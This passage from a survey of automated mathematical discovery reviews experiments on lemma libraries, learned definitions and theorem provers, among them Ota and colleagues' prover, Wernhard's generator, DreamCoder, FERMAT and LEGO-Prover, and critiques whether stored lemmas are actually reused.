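As an outside test, Ota and colleagues used the 30 problems that Poesia and colleagues had collected from Kleene's textbook. The discovered theorems covered nine of them (30%). GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, proved seven (about 23%) at its highest reasoning setting. But GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while the prover had run more than 1.2 million episodes. Ota and colleagues say they aren't claiming that their method generally outperforms language models. The comparison does show that the problems take some work to prove in this system,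 even for a model that could easily recognize the statements as true.

### Lending the lemmas to GPT-5

A more informative experiment gave the lemmas to the language models. With the library in the prompt, GPT-4o and all the GPT-5 variants proved more of the Kleene problems. One that GPT-5 solved only with the lemmas, at its highest setting, was A → (¬A → B), which says that anything follows from a contradiction. Its proof used two of them:

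- Thm1: ¬A → (A → B)
- Thm2: (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

Thm1 is the goal with its two premises swapped. Thm2 is Ax2 with an extra premise D. The next seven moves use both lemmas to prove the goal.

| Move | Formula it puts on top of the stack |
|---|---|
| Ax1 | P → (Q → P) |
| Thm1 | ¬A → (A → B) |
| Thm2 | (X → (Y → Z)) → (D → ((X → Y) → (X → Z))) |
| modus ponens | D → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)) |
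| Ax2 | (X → (Y → Z)) → ((X → Y) → (X → Z)) |
| modus ponens | (D → (¬A → A)) → (D → (¬A → B)) |
| modus ponens | A → (¬A → B) |

The first use of modus ponens applies Thm2 to Thm1, and the second applies Ax2 to the result. D can still be any formula at this point. The last step sets D to A because A → (¬A → A) is an instance of Ax1, which is already at the bottom of the stack.

Thm2 shortens the proof, even though it looks like the kind of padding a selection rule should remove. Without it, the proof takes two more moves, because it has to apply Ax2 to Thm1 and then use Ax1 to add the premise D. Thm1 saves six moves, since it replaces a seven-move proof from the axioms (Ax1, Ax3, Ax1, modus ponens, Ax2, modus ponens, modus ponens). A proof with neither lemma therefore takes fifteen moves.

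A blind search would still do better without the library. By the calculation in the theory section, fifteen moves with four options each give about 1.1 billion sequences without the library, and seven moves with 42 options each give about 230 billion with it. The lemmas help only a prover that can tell to some extent which ones to use, as GPT-5 evidently could.

Ota and colleagues list five lemmas that GPT-5 used in three such proofs, and all five can be proved from the axioms in seven moves, the most that an episode allows. They could therefore all date from the first generation, in which case a program that listed every seven-move proof would have found them too. The learned policy matters more for later lemmas, and these examples provide little evidence about them.

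The paper describes the lemmas as external knowledge for language models. That may overstate what they add, because GPT-5 presumably already knew that a contradiction implies anything. The prompt allowed it to cite this fact in one step without deriving it. The experiment has no control with 38 lemmas from a textbook or 38 drawn at random from the buffer, either of which might have helped as much. Also, if a stored lemma is one of the 30 problems, citing it is a complete proof, and the overall success rates don't separate such cases.

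Propositional logic is an unusually easy setting for this experiment. An eight-row truth table shows whether any formula with three variables is always true, so the only difficulty is finding a proof in the required form. Truth tables cannot decide statements of arithmetic, and a seven-move limit would be much more restrictive there. Ota and colleagues name first-order logic and set theory as future tests.

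### Rewarding a conjecturer for useful lemmas

UseFor adds a library to Minimo, which Poesia and colleagues designed to start every proof from the axioms. In *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, Kasriel and colleagues (2025) keep Minimo's training loop and add a test of usefulness, which measures how much later proofs reuse a theorem and how much the theorem raises the likelihood of those proofs.

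The second criterion, whether the lemma made the proof more likely, is a sensible addition to the first. A prover might cite a lemma often only because it fits many positions, even though the other available steps would have worked just as well. A rule that uses both criteria gives such a lemma little credit.

The experiments cover Minimo's three domains. Kasriel and colleagues measure intrinsic usefulness by how often proofs use the lemmas, and extrinsic usefulness by asking a language model to evaluate them. They report that the trained system generates many theorems that are useful by both measures.

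This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether a library prevents the padding described in the previous section. If a conjecturer keeps writing statements with unnecessary multiplications by the identity element e, then a lemma that removes them will appear in many proofs and make those proofs more likely. It would do well on both criteria without advancing the mathematics. A language model might rate such a lemma as dull, so the outside judgment is a useful check. But the model is trained on human mathematics, and it could easily rate a lemma like Thm2 as useless. Ota and colleagues make a related point when they compare their work with UseFor. They wanted to know whether discovered theorems improve another system's proofs, not just whether they appear useful.

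### Lemmas from a generator that does not learn

The best evidence that lemmas derived from axioms can help other provers comes from Wernhard's program, which generates theorems by enumerating proofs and uses no neural network. It combines axioms by modus ponens, roughly from small proofs to large ones, and works out the most general theorem that each combination proves. If the formulas in a combination don't match, the combination proves nothing, and the program can skip every larger proof that contains it.

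Seven straightforward runs proved 554 of the 1,374 Metamath theorems in Wernhard's test set. To prove more, he took proofs from smaller runs and merged every repeated piece, so that each appeared only once. He then ranked the pieces by how many steps this saved across the collection, which is (u − 1) × s for a piece with s steps that occurs u times. The theorem that a high-ranking piece proves becomes a lemma.

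With these lemmas as extra axioms, the generator proved 143 further theorems. The proofs that supplied the lemmas had included proofs of only five theorems outside the original 554, so pieces of easy proofs helped with harder ones. The 143 theorems are the combined total from 13 runs, which Wernhard selected from 100 because they did well together. The median run proved 31.5 of the harder theorems.

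Wernhard also gave the lemmas to four existing provers, which had not been used to choose them. The gains for Vampire and leanCoP in the theory section are each prover's best among seven lemma sets. Results from three of the sets show how much the lemmas' effect varies between provers.

| Prover | No lemmas | 100 lemmas | 1,000 lemmas | 12,000 lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vampire | 1,023 | 1,290 | 1,179 | 1,064 |
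| E | 906 | 893 | 999 | 935 |
| Prover9 | 289 | 353 | 438 | 297 |
| leanCoP | 90 | 527 | 607 | 609 |

The sets differ in how Wernhard produced them as well as in size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of library size. Still, Vampire gained most from a small library and lost nearly all the benefit with 12,000 lemmas. E did worse with three of the seven sets than with no lemmas. Only leanCoP, the weakest prover without lemmas, did best with the largest set.

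Some of the gains are theorems that need almost no search, because they are special cases of a lemma in the set. There are 62 such theorems for the set of 100 lemmas and 254 for the set of 12,000. They could account for nearly half of leanCoP's improvement with the largest set. They can account for at most 62 of the 267 additional theorems that Vampire proves with 100 lemmas, so most of that gain comes from real help with proofs.

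Compression wasn't clearly the best way to find lemmas that people would recognize. Wernhard ranked the same set of about 10,000 candidates separately by the saving from compression, by the length of the statement, and by how deeply the statement is nested. Half of the top 64 by saving proved a theorem in the Metamath test set, but ranking the shallowest statements first did better up to about rank 64. All the candidates had already passed one test of usefulness, since each occurred at least twice in the original proofs.

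Wernhard would like to build lemma selection into the generator, but he explains that the obvious approach fails. A piece's saving comes from the larger proofs that contain it, and a newly generated proof isn't yet part of any larger one. Its saving is therefore zero when the program must decide whether to keep it. Reprovability has an advantage here because the program can estimate it before anything has used the theorem.

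### Predicting usefulness before it shows

Another way around the problem is to learn what useful theorems look like. Vallander (2026) trained neural networks to do this in his master's thesis, *Learning the intrinsic value of theorems*. His program starts from axioms and derives theorems at random. A theorem gains "intrinsic value" when it helps to derive other theorems that the program classes as beautiful.

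A beautiful theorem must be fairly short, and neither it nor any part of it may be a special case of something already known. The second condition removes theorems of the form D → T with an idle premise D, which pass Ota and colleagues' generality filter. A beautiful theorem also needs a high ratio of different symbols to total symbols, counting all variables as one symbol. For "false if and only if not true", written F ↔ ¬T, the ratio is 4/4 = 1. For Ax2 it is 2/13, or about 0.15, far below the threshold of 0.4 that Vallander used in propositional logic. A theorem that is not beautiful can still have intrinsic value if beautiful theorems follow from it.

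TPTP's older *Usefulness* score works in much the same way. It is the fraction of a theorem's direct consequences that are interesting. In set theory, for instance, X ∪ X = X is useful, while X = X seldom is.

Vallander's formula credits a theorem for several generations of its consequences, and a constant α controls how much the distant ones count. He tested each ranking by giving the program the top 2,000 theorems and counting the beautiful theorems the program found while generating a million more. He averaged the counts over ten runs.

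| Ranking of the starting theorems | Propositional logic | Arithmetic with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic value, almost only direct consequences | 14,656 | 11,582 |
| Intrinsic value, all consequences equally | 2,268 | 3,142 |
| Beauty | 5,109 | 268 |
| Shortness | 2,519 | 3,189 |
| Random order | 3,921 | 1,091 |

In arithmetic, the theorems ranked most beautiful were the worst ones to start from. They included several versions of "0 is not a successor", which are tidy but lead to few other theorems. The most valuable theorems included s + t = t + s and t + 0 = t, which a person would also keep.

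Giving theorems credit for their distant consequences made the ranking worse. Vallander had expected it to help because he thought a few theorems would open up whole areas, as some discoveries have done in mathematics. He suggests there may have been too few theorems to get a clear signal. The program also recorded only one derivation of each theorem, although many have several.

The networks then learned to tell theorems with intrinsic value from those without, with 79% to 82% accuracy on a balanced test, where guessing would give 50%. Vallander used the best network to decide which theorems to store and to favor promising ones when deriving new theorems. In runs of a million theorems, this raised the average number of beautiful theorems from 2,992 to 15,904, and the number of unique ones from 1,761 to 7,660.

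So a network can recognize some of what makes a statement productive using only its form. The theorems these statements help produce are less impressive. Vallander says that the program still gives its users large numbers of theorems such as "if 1 + 1 = 3, then 2 + 2 = 5", which count as beautiful unless it has already proved that 1 + 1 isn't 3. The network also learned to identify statements that help prove these theorems. He didn't test whether the valuable theorems help a prover solve problems from other sources.

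### Comparing the rules

The table sets out what each project keeps and the main test of its lemmas.

| Work | What it keeps | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Ota and colleagues | general theorems that the policy can't reliably reprove | proofs by GPT models on 30 problems |
| Kasriel and colleagues | theorems that later proofs reuse and that make them more likely | frequency of use and a language model's judgment |
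| Wernhard | theorems whose proofs compress a large set of proofs | four other provers on 1,374 problems |
| Gromov and Evdokimov | theorems that many proofs can share | length of proofs from outside collections |
| Vallander | theorems that lead directly to "beautiful" ones | output of the same generator |

Only two studies, Wernhard's and that of Ota and colleagues, tested whether their lemmas help a different prover. Wernhard's test is much stronger because it used 46 times as many problems and several lemma sets, some of which made the prover perform worse. Neither study compared its rule for selecting lemmas with a simpler one. Vallander compared several rules, but only inside his own program. So there is good evidence that lemmas grown from axioms can help an outside prover, but hardly any about which rule finds the most helpful ones.

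The choice of rule could matter, because the rules disagree about simple lemmas. Gromov and Evdokimov describe a 16-step proof that three of their ten lemmas shorten to nine steps, and one of the three supplies an instance of A → A. A rule that counts uses will keep a lemma like that. But a policy should soon learn the five-move proof of A → A, which would bring the lemma's reprovability close to 1, and Ota and colleagues' rule would then pass over it. Proving it again would still use five of the seven moves in an episode. Reprovability measures how likely a proof is to succeed but not how many moves it takes, so it can undervalue easy results that are needed often. Counting uses can undervalue a hard theorem that the prover has reached only once, because the theorem has had no chance to be used.

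Some lemmas may be so widely useful that the exact rule hardly matters. One of Gromov and Evdokimov's lemmas appeared in all five runs of their program and by itself shortened 331 of 475 finished proofs of familiar theorems in a second collection.

None of these propositional libraries contains a definition that the program made. In one problem, GPT-5 used Ota and colleagues' lemmas to prove that B implies A whenever A and B are equivalent. With a symbol for equivalence, this is (A ↔ B) → (B → A), which has seven symbols apart from the brackets. In the vocabulary of the axioms, it has fifteen. Ota and colleagues' prover could store any number of lemmas about that longer pattern, but it could not name the pattern.

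## Experiments in which the system makes its own definitions

Systems use several methods to find patterns to name. Some look for fragments that recur in their solutions to earlier problems. Others, such as HR, apply fixed rules to the concepts they already have. Still others fit formulas to data and favor the ones that lead to provable statements. Each method has produced concepts that mathematicians or programmers recognize, but people supplied much of the knowledge behind them, sometimes in ways that are easy to overlook.

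### Turning repeated code into named functions

DreamCoder writes short computer programs and builds a library of functions from them. It doesn't prove theorems, but it is a clear example of library learning, which means extracting reusable pieces from past solutions and storing them for new problems. In most of the experiments by Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, a task consists of a few examples, such as several lists of numbers with their sorted versions, and the system has to write a program that reproduces them. It starts with some basic functions and an untrained neural network, and repeats three phases:

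1. While "awake", it tries to solve tasks by listing candidate programs, starting with those to which the network gives the highest probability.
2. In the abstraction phase, it compares the programs that worked. It adds a function to the library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the rewritten programs.
3. In the dreaming phase, it trains the network, half on tasks it has solved and half on new tasks that it creates by running random programs written with the current library.

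Suppose DreamCoder has learned to double every number in a list and to subtract one from every number. If it has no function for working through a list, each program has to call itself on the rest of the list:

- double(L): if L is empty, return the empty list. Otherwise, put first(L) + first(L) in front of double(rest(L)).
- decrease(L): if L is empty, return the empty list. Otherwise, put first(L) − 1 in front of decrease(rest(L)).

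These programs share everything except what they do to the first element. But the difference sits in the middle of the code, so a search for identical passages would find only pieces of the pattern. DreamCoder therefore rewrites the programs in equivalent forms. It can replace first(L) + first(L) with f(first(L)), where f(x) = x + x, and first(L) − 1 with f(first(L)), where f(x) = x − 1. Everything outside f is now the same and can become a library function:

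- map(f, L): if L is empty, return the empty list. Otherwise, put f(first(L)) in front of map(f, rest(L)).

Both original programs can each be rewritten as a single call to map, one of the basic tools of functional programming. There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs in this example. Ellis and colleagues developed a compact way to represent all these rewrites, so the search takes minutes instead of centuries.

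This partly solves a problem from the theory section, where the common form of several proofs could be seen only after somebody had restated them. However, DreamCoder considers only rewritings within three steps of evaluation from the original program. Mathematicians had to restate theorems about limits much more thoroughly to arrive at the concept of a filter.

Functions in DreamCoder's library can call functions it learned earlier. In one experiment with lists, it learned a function that filters a list, used that to build one that finds the largest element, and used that in turn to build one that finds the nth largest. It then sorted lists by taking the nth largest element for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, but it would have 32 if written with only the starting functions. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the longer version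 would take more than 10⁷² years.

The experiments also included versions without the library or without the network, and versions that stored whole solutions instead of extracting parts of them. The full system solved the most new tasks in every domain. It solved nearly all the new tasks in drawing pictures and planning towers of blocks, while no other version solved more than 60% of them. The library and the network complement each other, as the calculation in the theory section suggests.

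In the most demanding experiment, DreamCoder started with little more than the basic operations of the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and a general way to write recursive functions. After about a year of processor time across 64 processors, it had solved all 20 tasks and rebuilt much of the standard set of functions used in functional programming, including map.

People contributed mainly by choosing the tasks, which resembled exercises from introductory programming courses. The system adds a function to its library only if the function shortens solutions to such exercises. Programmers adopted the map function because it is useful for this kind of work, so these tasks made the system more likely to rediscover it. Ellis and colleagues think that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI, and they prefer to build in functions that people already know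 to be useful.

### Named steps in algebra proofs

In languages such as Lean, a proof is a kind of program, so the same idea can apply to theorem proving. *Peano* (Poesia and Goodman, 2022) tested it on five sections of the algebra course from the education website Khan Academy. The sections lead from evaluating expressions to solving equations such as 3x − 1 = 2. The agent started with axioms such as a + b = b + a and a + 0 = a, and rules for performing the same operation on both sides of an equation. The agent trained a policy on the solutions it found.

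Without a library, the agent mastered the first two sections but could solve only trivial equations, such as x + 0 = 10, in the rest. Even x + 1 = 2 takes many steps to solve from the axioms. The agent has to subtract 1 from both sides, regroup (x + 1) − 1 as x + (1 − 1), evaluate 1 − 1, remove the 0, and evaluate 2 − 1. It also needs steps to substitute these results into the equation. An agent choosing at random would find the shortest solution about once in 10¹² attempts.

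Poesia and Goodman then let the agent create tactics, which are named sequences of proof steps. After each batch of problems, it compares segments of its solutions that have the same length. If two segments use the same axioms or tactics in the same order, it forms the most specific template that covers both, with parameters where they differ. One tactic applies a + 0 = a to an expression and then uses the result to simplify another expression. The score for a tactic is

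matching segments × (steps − 1) / parameters.

For example, a three-step tactic with two parameters that matches 40 segments scores 40 × 2 / 2 = 40. Multiplying 40 by 2 gives the number of steps the tactic would save, and dividing by the number of parameters favors more specific tactics.

Before training the policy again, the agent rewrites all its old solutions with the new tactics. This helps with another problem from the theory section, which is that a policy has no examples of how to use a newly stored lemma. The rewritten solutions provide such examples as soon as a tactic exists.

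With tactics, the agent learned to solve all five sections. At one stage it had 18 tactics and solved a simple equation in three steps, by performing an operation on both sides and then simplifying each side with a tactic. Random choices would produce this solution about 1.28 times in a million, so the tactics made a blind search over a million times more likely to succeed, despite the extra options. In the propositional example from the previous section, by contrast, the lemmas made a blind search less efficient.

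Poesia and Goodman also used the tactics to work out which problems depended on which, and put those needing fewer tactics before those that built on them. A second agent had to learn its own tactics but saw the problems in this order, and it learned faster than the first.

People wrote the axioms and the problem templates, taking most of the content from a course designed so that later exercises build on earlier ones. They wrote the axioms in a form that limits how many steps are possible at once, and they made arithmetic on known numbers a single step.

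A tactic names a way of proving things but adds nothing to the language of the statements, so the equations in the last section use the same symbols as those in the first. Poesia and Goodman also point out that the agent learns no new theorems. A tactic that proved n² > 0 for several different numbers would suggest a general theorem, but the agent would not state it.

### Nine rules for making definitions

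*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a system can learn how to develop a theory. Unlike the Peano agent, FERMAT adds mathematical concepts that later statements can use. It represents the current theory as a graph whose nodes are definitions, conjectures and theorems. The edges show which earlier items the system used to make each new one, and by which rule.

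At each step, the system can add a definition, add a conjecture, or send a conjecture to Z3, an automated prover. If Z3 proves the conjecture within two seconds, it becomes a theorem. If Z3 refutes it, the system marks it false and, where possible, stores a counterexample. Each definition comes with a formula, code for testing it on particular numbers, and lists of examples and non-examples.

The nine rules for definitions extend those of HR.

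| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compose | combines two concepts | "even" and "square" give "even square" |
| Exists | says that some value meets a condition | "x × z = y for some z" gives "x divides y" |
| ForAll | says that every value meets a condition | "x divides every y" |
| MapIterate | repeats a function | repeated addition gives multiplication |
| Match | makes inputs equal | x × y gives x × x |
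| Specialize | fixes an input or the output | "x divides y" gives "2 divides y" |
| Negate | reverses a condition | "even" gives "not even" |
| Size | counts the values that meet a condition | "x divides y" gives the number of divisors of y |
| Constant | turns an example into a named value | 6, from a list of even numbers |

Four more rules produce conjectures that one definition implies another, that two definitions are equivalent, that nothing satisfies a definition, or that only certain listed values satisfy it.

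Prime numbers can be reached from the successor function, which adds 1 to a number, in five steps:

1. MapIterate applies the successor function n times to x, which gives x + n.
2. MapIterate starts from 0 and adds x to it n times, which gives multiplication.
3. Exists turns multiplication into divisibility.
4. Size counts the divisors of a number.
5. Specialize selects the numbers for which this count is 2, which are the primes.

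A system that starts with only 0 and the successor function needs a step or two to define the number 2. Each step is simple, but most other ways of applying the rules produce dull concepts, so FERMAT, like HR, needs a measure of interestingness. Its policy first uses the measure to choose which definitions to work with. It then takes a random sample of possible actions and uses the measure again to choose among the new items they would produce.

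### Letting a language model write the measure

AM, HR and the conjecture generator Graffiti all used measures of interestingness designed by people, as *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) recounts. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead developed EvoAbstract, which searches for a measure by trial and error. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes candidate measures as short Python programs. Each program guides FERMAT through several runs and earns a point whenever FERMAT reaches an item on a list of known mathematics. The model then receives some of the best programs and writes variations of them.

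Every eight rounds, the language model also extracts useful subroutines from the best programs and stores them for use in later programs. This is library learning, but the library holds pieces of scoring programs, not mathematics. Without this step, EvoAbstract is essentially the same as an earlier method called FunSearch.

The table gives the average number of listed items that FERMAT found in a 60-second run. The arithmetic start includes 0, 1, 2, addition, multiplication, divisibility, "at most" and equality. The last column is for a finite number system with 27 elements. Comprehensibility, which favors concepts with few construction steps, was the best of HR's measures.

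| Measure | Successor, zero and equality | Arithmetic | 27-element system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The evolved measures clearly beat the handwritten ones, except from the smallest starting point, where the gain is modest. Storing subroutines doesn't seem to have helped overall. In arithmetic, EvoAbstract beat FunSearch by only 1.57 items, and its results had a standard deviation of 10.50 across four runs. In the other two settings, it improved faster at first but finished behind. Tsoukalas and colleagues call this problem abstraction "lock-in", meaning that once the library contained certain subroutines, it was difficult to get the language model to write programs different enough to score higher.

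Even the best average, 23.98, is only 13% of the 180 items on the number theory list. The search used the same list as the final test, whereas nobody had tuned HR's measures to it. The results therefore show that FERMAT can learn to find more of the items on a given list, but they don't show whether the learned measure would work in another area of mathematics.

The programs that GPT-4o wrote as measures in a single attempt scored 5.26 on average from the smallest starting point, hardly better than random choice. They tended to favor concepts with many construction steps and connections, so FERMAT produced increasingly convoluted definitions. The conjecturers rewarded for difficulty had failed in much the same way.

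### What happened when FERMAT found the primes

FERMAT started from successor, zero and equality and reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that it found primality when it started from arithmetic instead. That starting point already includes divisibility and the number 2, so FERMAT needs only two steps, Size and then Specialize, to define the primes.

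Many of the most important items on the list involve prime numbers, so finding the primes should have made much more of the theory reachable. But by the time FERMAT found them, the graph was so large that it obstructed useful actions with the new concept. Several rules combine two definitions, so 100 definitions give 10,000 ordered pairs to consider, and 1,000 give a million. The best measures also gave equality too high a score, which filled the graph with redundant statements. Merging equivalent definitions would have reduced the redundancy, but checking for equivalence with Z3 took too long.

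FERMAT was also worse at finding the listed conjectures than the listed definitions. In the 27-element system, for instance, it defined the operation of adding an element to itself three times but never conjectured that the result is always zero.

Human knowledge enters through the production rules, the language model and the list. The list is probably the most important, since the reward is zero for anything that isn't on it. If FERMAT found a valuable concept that mathematicians had never considered, the measure that led to it would get no reward for it. Most of the number theory list comes from an introductory textbook. It includes several versions of some concepts so that the system can earn rewards by different routes.

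The language model's influence is harder to judge. The model was trained on a lot of text about which mathematics people find interesting. Its programs can look up facts such as a concept's age, examples and construction steps, but not the formula that defines it, so it is difficult for the model to write a program that simply favors famous concepts.

### Recovering homology from data about surfaces

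In 1758, Leonhard Euler conjectured that every polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a polyhedron shaped like a picture frame gives 0 because it has a hole. Mathematicians explained such exceptions with homology, which uses linear algebra to describe the shape of a surface. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could find the connection between Euler's formula and homology from data.

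They divided surfaces into triangles and described each surface with two matrices. The first, ∂₁, records which vertices lie at the ends of each edge, and ∂₂ records which edges surround each triangle. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent columns, and its nullity is the number of remaining columns. Homology combines these into three Betti numbers:

- b₀ = V − rank(∂₁), which counts the separate pieces of the surface.
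- b₁ = nullity(∂₁) − rank(∂₂), which is 0 for a sphere and 2 for a torus, the surface of a doughnut.
- b₂ = nullity(∂₂), which for a surface in one piece is 1 if the surface has two distinct sides and 0 otherwise.

The table works these out for a tetrahedron, which is topologically a sphere, and for a torus made from 14 triangles.

| | V, E, F | Rank and nullity of ∂₁ | Rank and nullity of ∂₂ | b₀, b₁, b₂ | V − E + F |
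|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4, 6, 4 | 3, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Torus | 7, 21, 14 | 6, 15 | 13, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0 |

In both cases, V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂. This equation holds in general. E is the rank plus the nullity of ∂₁, and F is the rank plus the nullity of ∂₂, so we can prove the equation by substituting these sums for E and F and rearranging the terms.

The program received the dimensions, ranks and nullities for many surfaces, but not the formulas for the Betti numbers or for V − E + F. It has two agents that learn by trial and error. The conjecturing agent controls symbolic regression, which searches for formulas that fit data. It first produces several simple formulas from parts of the data, then combines them into a statement with words such as "and", "not" and "implies". The agent adjusts which symbols the regression favors and how many formulas it produces.

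The skeptical agent sets the weight of each surface. It can leave out the tori at first and bring them in later as counterexamples. A program translates each statement into Lean, where a prover tries to prove it. If the prover finds a proof and the statement passes some checks for triviality, the conjecturing agent gets a large reward and the skeptical agent an equal penalty. If no statement succeeds, the round ends after 50 steps. The conjecturing agent also gets a small reward for longer statements.

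### Which parts of the system mattered

Aggarwal and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives the results for spheres and tori. The last column is the share of proved statements that contained b₁ or V − E + F.

| Version | Statements with b₁ | Statements with V − E + F | Proved statements with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.67% | 2.47% | 12.72% |
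| No reward for proofs | 3.24% | 2.44% | 7.02% |
| No skeptical agent | 4.63% | 2.39% | 5.90% |
| Random noise in the proof score | 1.99% | 1.15% | 7.84% |
| Regression only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Regression alone produced 750 statements without finding either concept. Training the conjecturing agent made the largest difference, since every version that did so found both. The proof reward and the skeptical agent increased the share of proved statements that used the concepts, but neither noticeably changed how often V − E + F appeared. The percentages also partly reflect how many statements each version made. For example, the full system used b₁ in about 23 of 410 statements, and the version without the proof reward in about 24 of 750.

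Four of the listed statements combine V − E + F with the Betti numbers in a meaningful way. One says that if V − E + F = b₂, then b₀ = b₁. Another says that if a connected, two-sided surface has b₁ = 0, then V − E + F isn't 0. This is true but weaker than Euler's formula, which gives 2. None of the listed statements gives the full equation, and one is true only because it assumes b₁ is both 0 and 2.

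The choice of data had a large effect. When Aggarwal and colleagues added Klein bottles, which are one-sided surfaces, the system found the Betti numbers much more often. They suggest this happened because b₂ could now change while b₀ stayed the same.

They also acknowledge that describing surfaces with these matrices was itself a historic breakthrough, which their experiment can't fully control for. Once the ranks and nullities are given, b₁ is the difference between two of them. The program did select this difference from many others, which regression alone failed to do, but whoever first thought of computing the ranks had already invented much of homology.

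The system also never defines b₁ as a named term. It writes out the formula in every statement that uses it, and people recognize the formula as b₁ afterwards.

### Judging a discovery when people chose the ingredients

To judge the human contribution to a discovery, it is better to compare how often the system and a simpler search with the same ingredients find the concept than to count the steps from the starting material to it. Counting steps makes FERMAT's discovery of primality from arithmetic look small, and the discovery of b₁ too, but the zeros for regression alone show that a concept can be short to write down and still hard to single out. The experiments on FERMAT and on surfaces both include a comparison with a simpler search, which makes them easier to interpret than Lenat's reports on AM.

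This comparison doesn't show whether people chose the ingredients with the answer in mind. Aggarwal and colleagues selected ranks and nullities for a problem whose solution they knew, and Tsoukalas and colleagues made sure their rules could produce every item on their list. Both choices were reasonable because it is very hard to judge whether an unfamiliar concept is valuable. But testing a system only on known concepts can't show that it would find useful ones elsewhere. HR's refactorable numbers are better evidence on this point because they were new to its developers.

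### Inventing definitions and learning to prove with them

As of December 2026, no published system appears to combine starting from axioms, inventing definitions for use in its statements, and training its own prover to use them. The table shows systems that do these things separately.

| System | What it adds | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | named functions | write programs with these functions |
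| Peano agent | named sequences of proof steps | solve algebra problems with these sequences |
| Ota and colleagues' prover | lemmas | prove theorems with these lemmas |
| FERMAT with EvoAbstract | named mathematical concepts | choose which concepts to develop |
| Aggarwal and colleagues' system | formulas inside statements, without names | propose statements |

DreamCoder comes closest to combining definitions, proofs and learning, because it invents names and trains a network to use them. But it usually tests its programs on only a few examples, and a program that passes may still be wrong on other inputs. FERMAT has definitions and proofs, but its prover, Z3, doesn't improve with practice. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest connecting FERMAT to a system such as Lean, and say that learning to prove without prior knowledge is future work.

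Such a connection would also change how FERMAT could evaluate its definitions. Z3 currently reports only whether it proved a conjecture, refuted it or ran out of time, and the prover in the experiment on surfaces usually returns just a 1 or a 0, so neither system can measure whether a new definition made a proof shorter or easier to find. The Peano agent can measure this for its tactics because it keeps every step of its solutions. If FERMAT also had step-by-step proofs, it could rewrite the old ones with each new definition, keep the definitions that helped, and use the rewritten proofs to train a prover.

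## Library learning by language models that already know mathematics

Provers that run on language models can attempt much harder theorems than the axioms-only systems, and they provide the most direct tests of whether a growing library helps. In principle, a researcher can give the same model the same problems with and without its collected lemmas and compare how many it solves. But the results can be hard to interpret, because a system that builds a library usually also uses far more computation than one that doesn't, and its model may have already learned the lemmas in training.

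### LEGO-Prover's growing library

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes an early system of this kind, which used several versions of GPT-3.5 to write proofs for Isabelle. For each problem, the system received a formal statement and a proof in ordinary language, written by a person or by GPT-4, and had to turn that proof into one that Isabelle accepts. Two groups of processes, the prover and the evolver, ran at the same time and shared a database.

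The prover first breaks the informal proof into small steps, proposes lemmas that might help, and stores them as requests. It then retrieves a few library lemmas whose text resembles the requests or the problem, and writes a complete Isabelle file. Any lemma that Isabelle accepts joins the library, and any that fails becomes another request.

The evolver tries to prove the requested lemmas. It also rewrites stored lemmas to make them more useful, for example by replacing particular numbers with variables, or by making a simpler or harder version. Isabelle checks the results, and the system discards any that are too similar to lemmas it already has.

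With 100 attempts at each problem in miniF2F, LEGO-Prover solved 57.0% of the validation problems and 50.0% of the test problems, compared with 48.0% and 45.5% for the best earlier method. It also collected 22,532 lemmas in its library. With 50 attempts per problem, it solved 50.4% of the validation problems with the library and 47.1% without it. The gap widened as the library grew, and the developers concluded that the new lemmas were helping.

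But the version without a library also had no evolver, so it used much less computation. The developers' inspection also suggested that the lemmas played a limited part. Retrieved lemmas had helped with 24% of the 135 validation problems solved in one run. In about half of these cases, the proof copied a lemma directly, and in the rest, the model wrote a new lemma modeled on a stored one. Most of the copied lemmas were answers to requests, and those requests could have come from the same problem. A lemma that the system proves for one problem and uses only there is part of solving that problem, so storing it has little benefit.

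### How often a stored lemma was used again

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked how many lemmas appeared in more than one solution. They used LEGO-Prover's public logs of successful attempts, which contain 495 solutions from four runs. In these attempts, the prover was given 1,233 of the more than 20,000 lemmas in the library. Exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. Because the model might have reworded a lemma, they also searched for the lemmas' names. Six names appeared in two solutions, and none in three.

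The lemmas could still have helped indirectly, as examples to imitate or as material for the evolver. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem a separate database, so nothing could pass between problems. On 12 problems, this version solved one fewer than the full system. They suggested that LEGO-Prover's gains came mainly from self-correction, since the evolver retries lemmas that failed in earlier attempts. However, 12 problems are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from sharing.

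The same paper examines TroVE, which collects Python functions while solving mathematical word problems. Across 3,201 questions, TroVE reused only two of its functions in correct solutions, three times in total. One function tests whether a number is a perfect square, and the other tests whether a number is prime. With the library switched off, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested.

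Some months later, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) ran LEGO-Prover with newer models and looked for looser kinds of reuse by measuring how much of a lemma's text reappeared in a proof, allowing for edits and inserted text. Lemmas given to the prover matched single proofs more closely than other library lemmas did, so the model was using them. But they were no more likely than the others to match two different proofs, so they seem to have been too specific to help with a second problem.

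### What remained at equal compute

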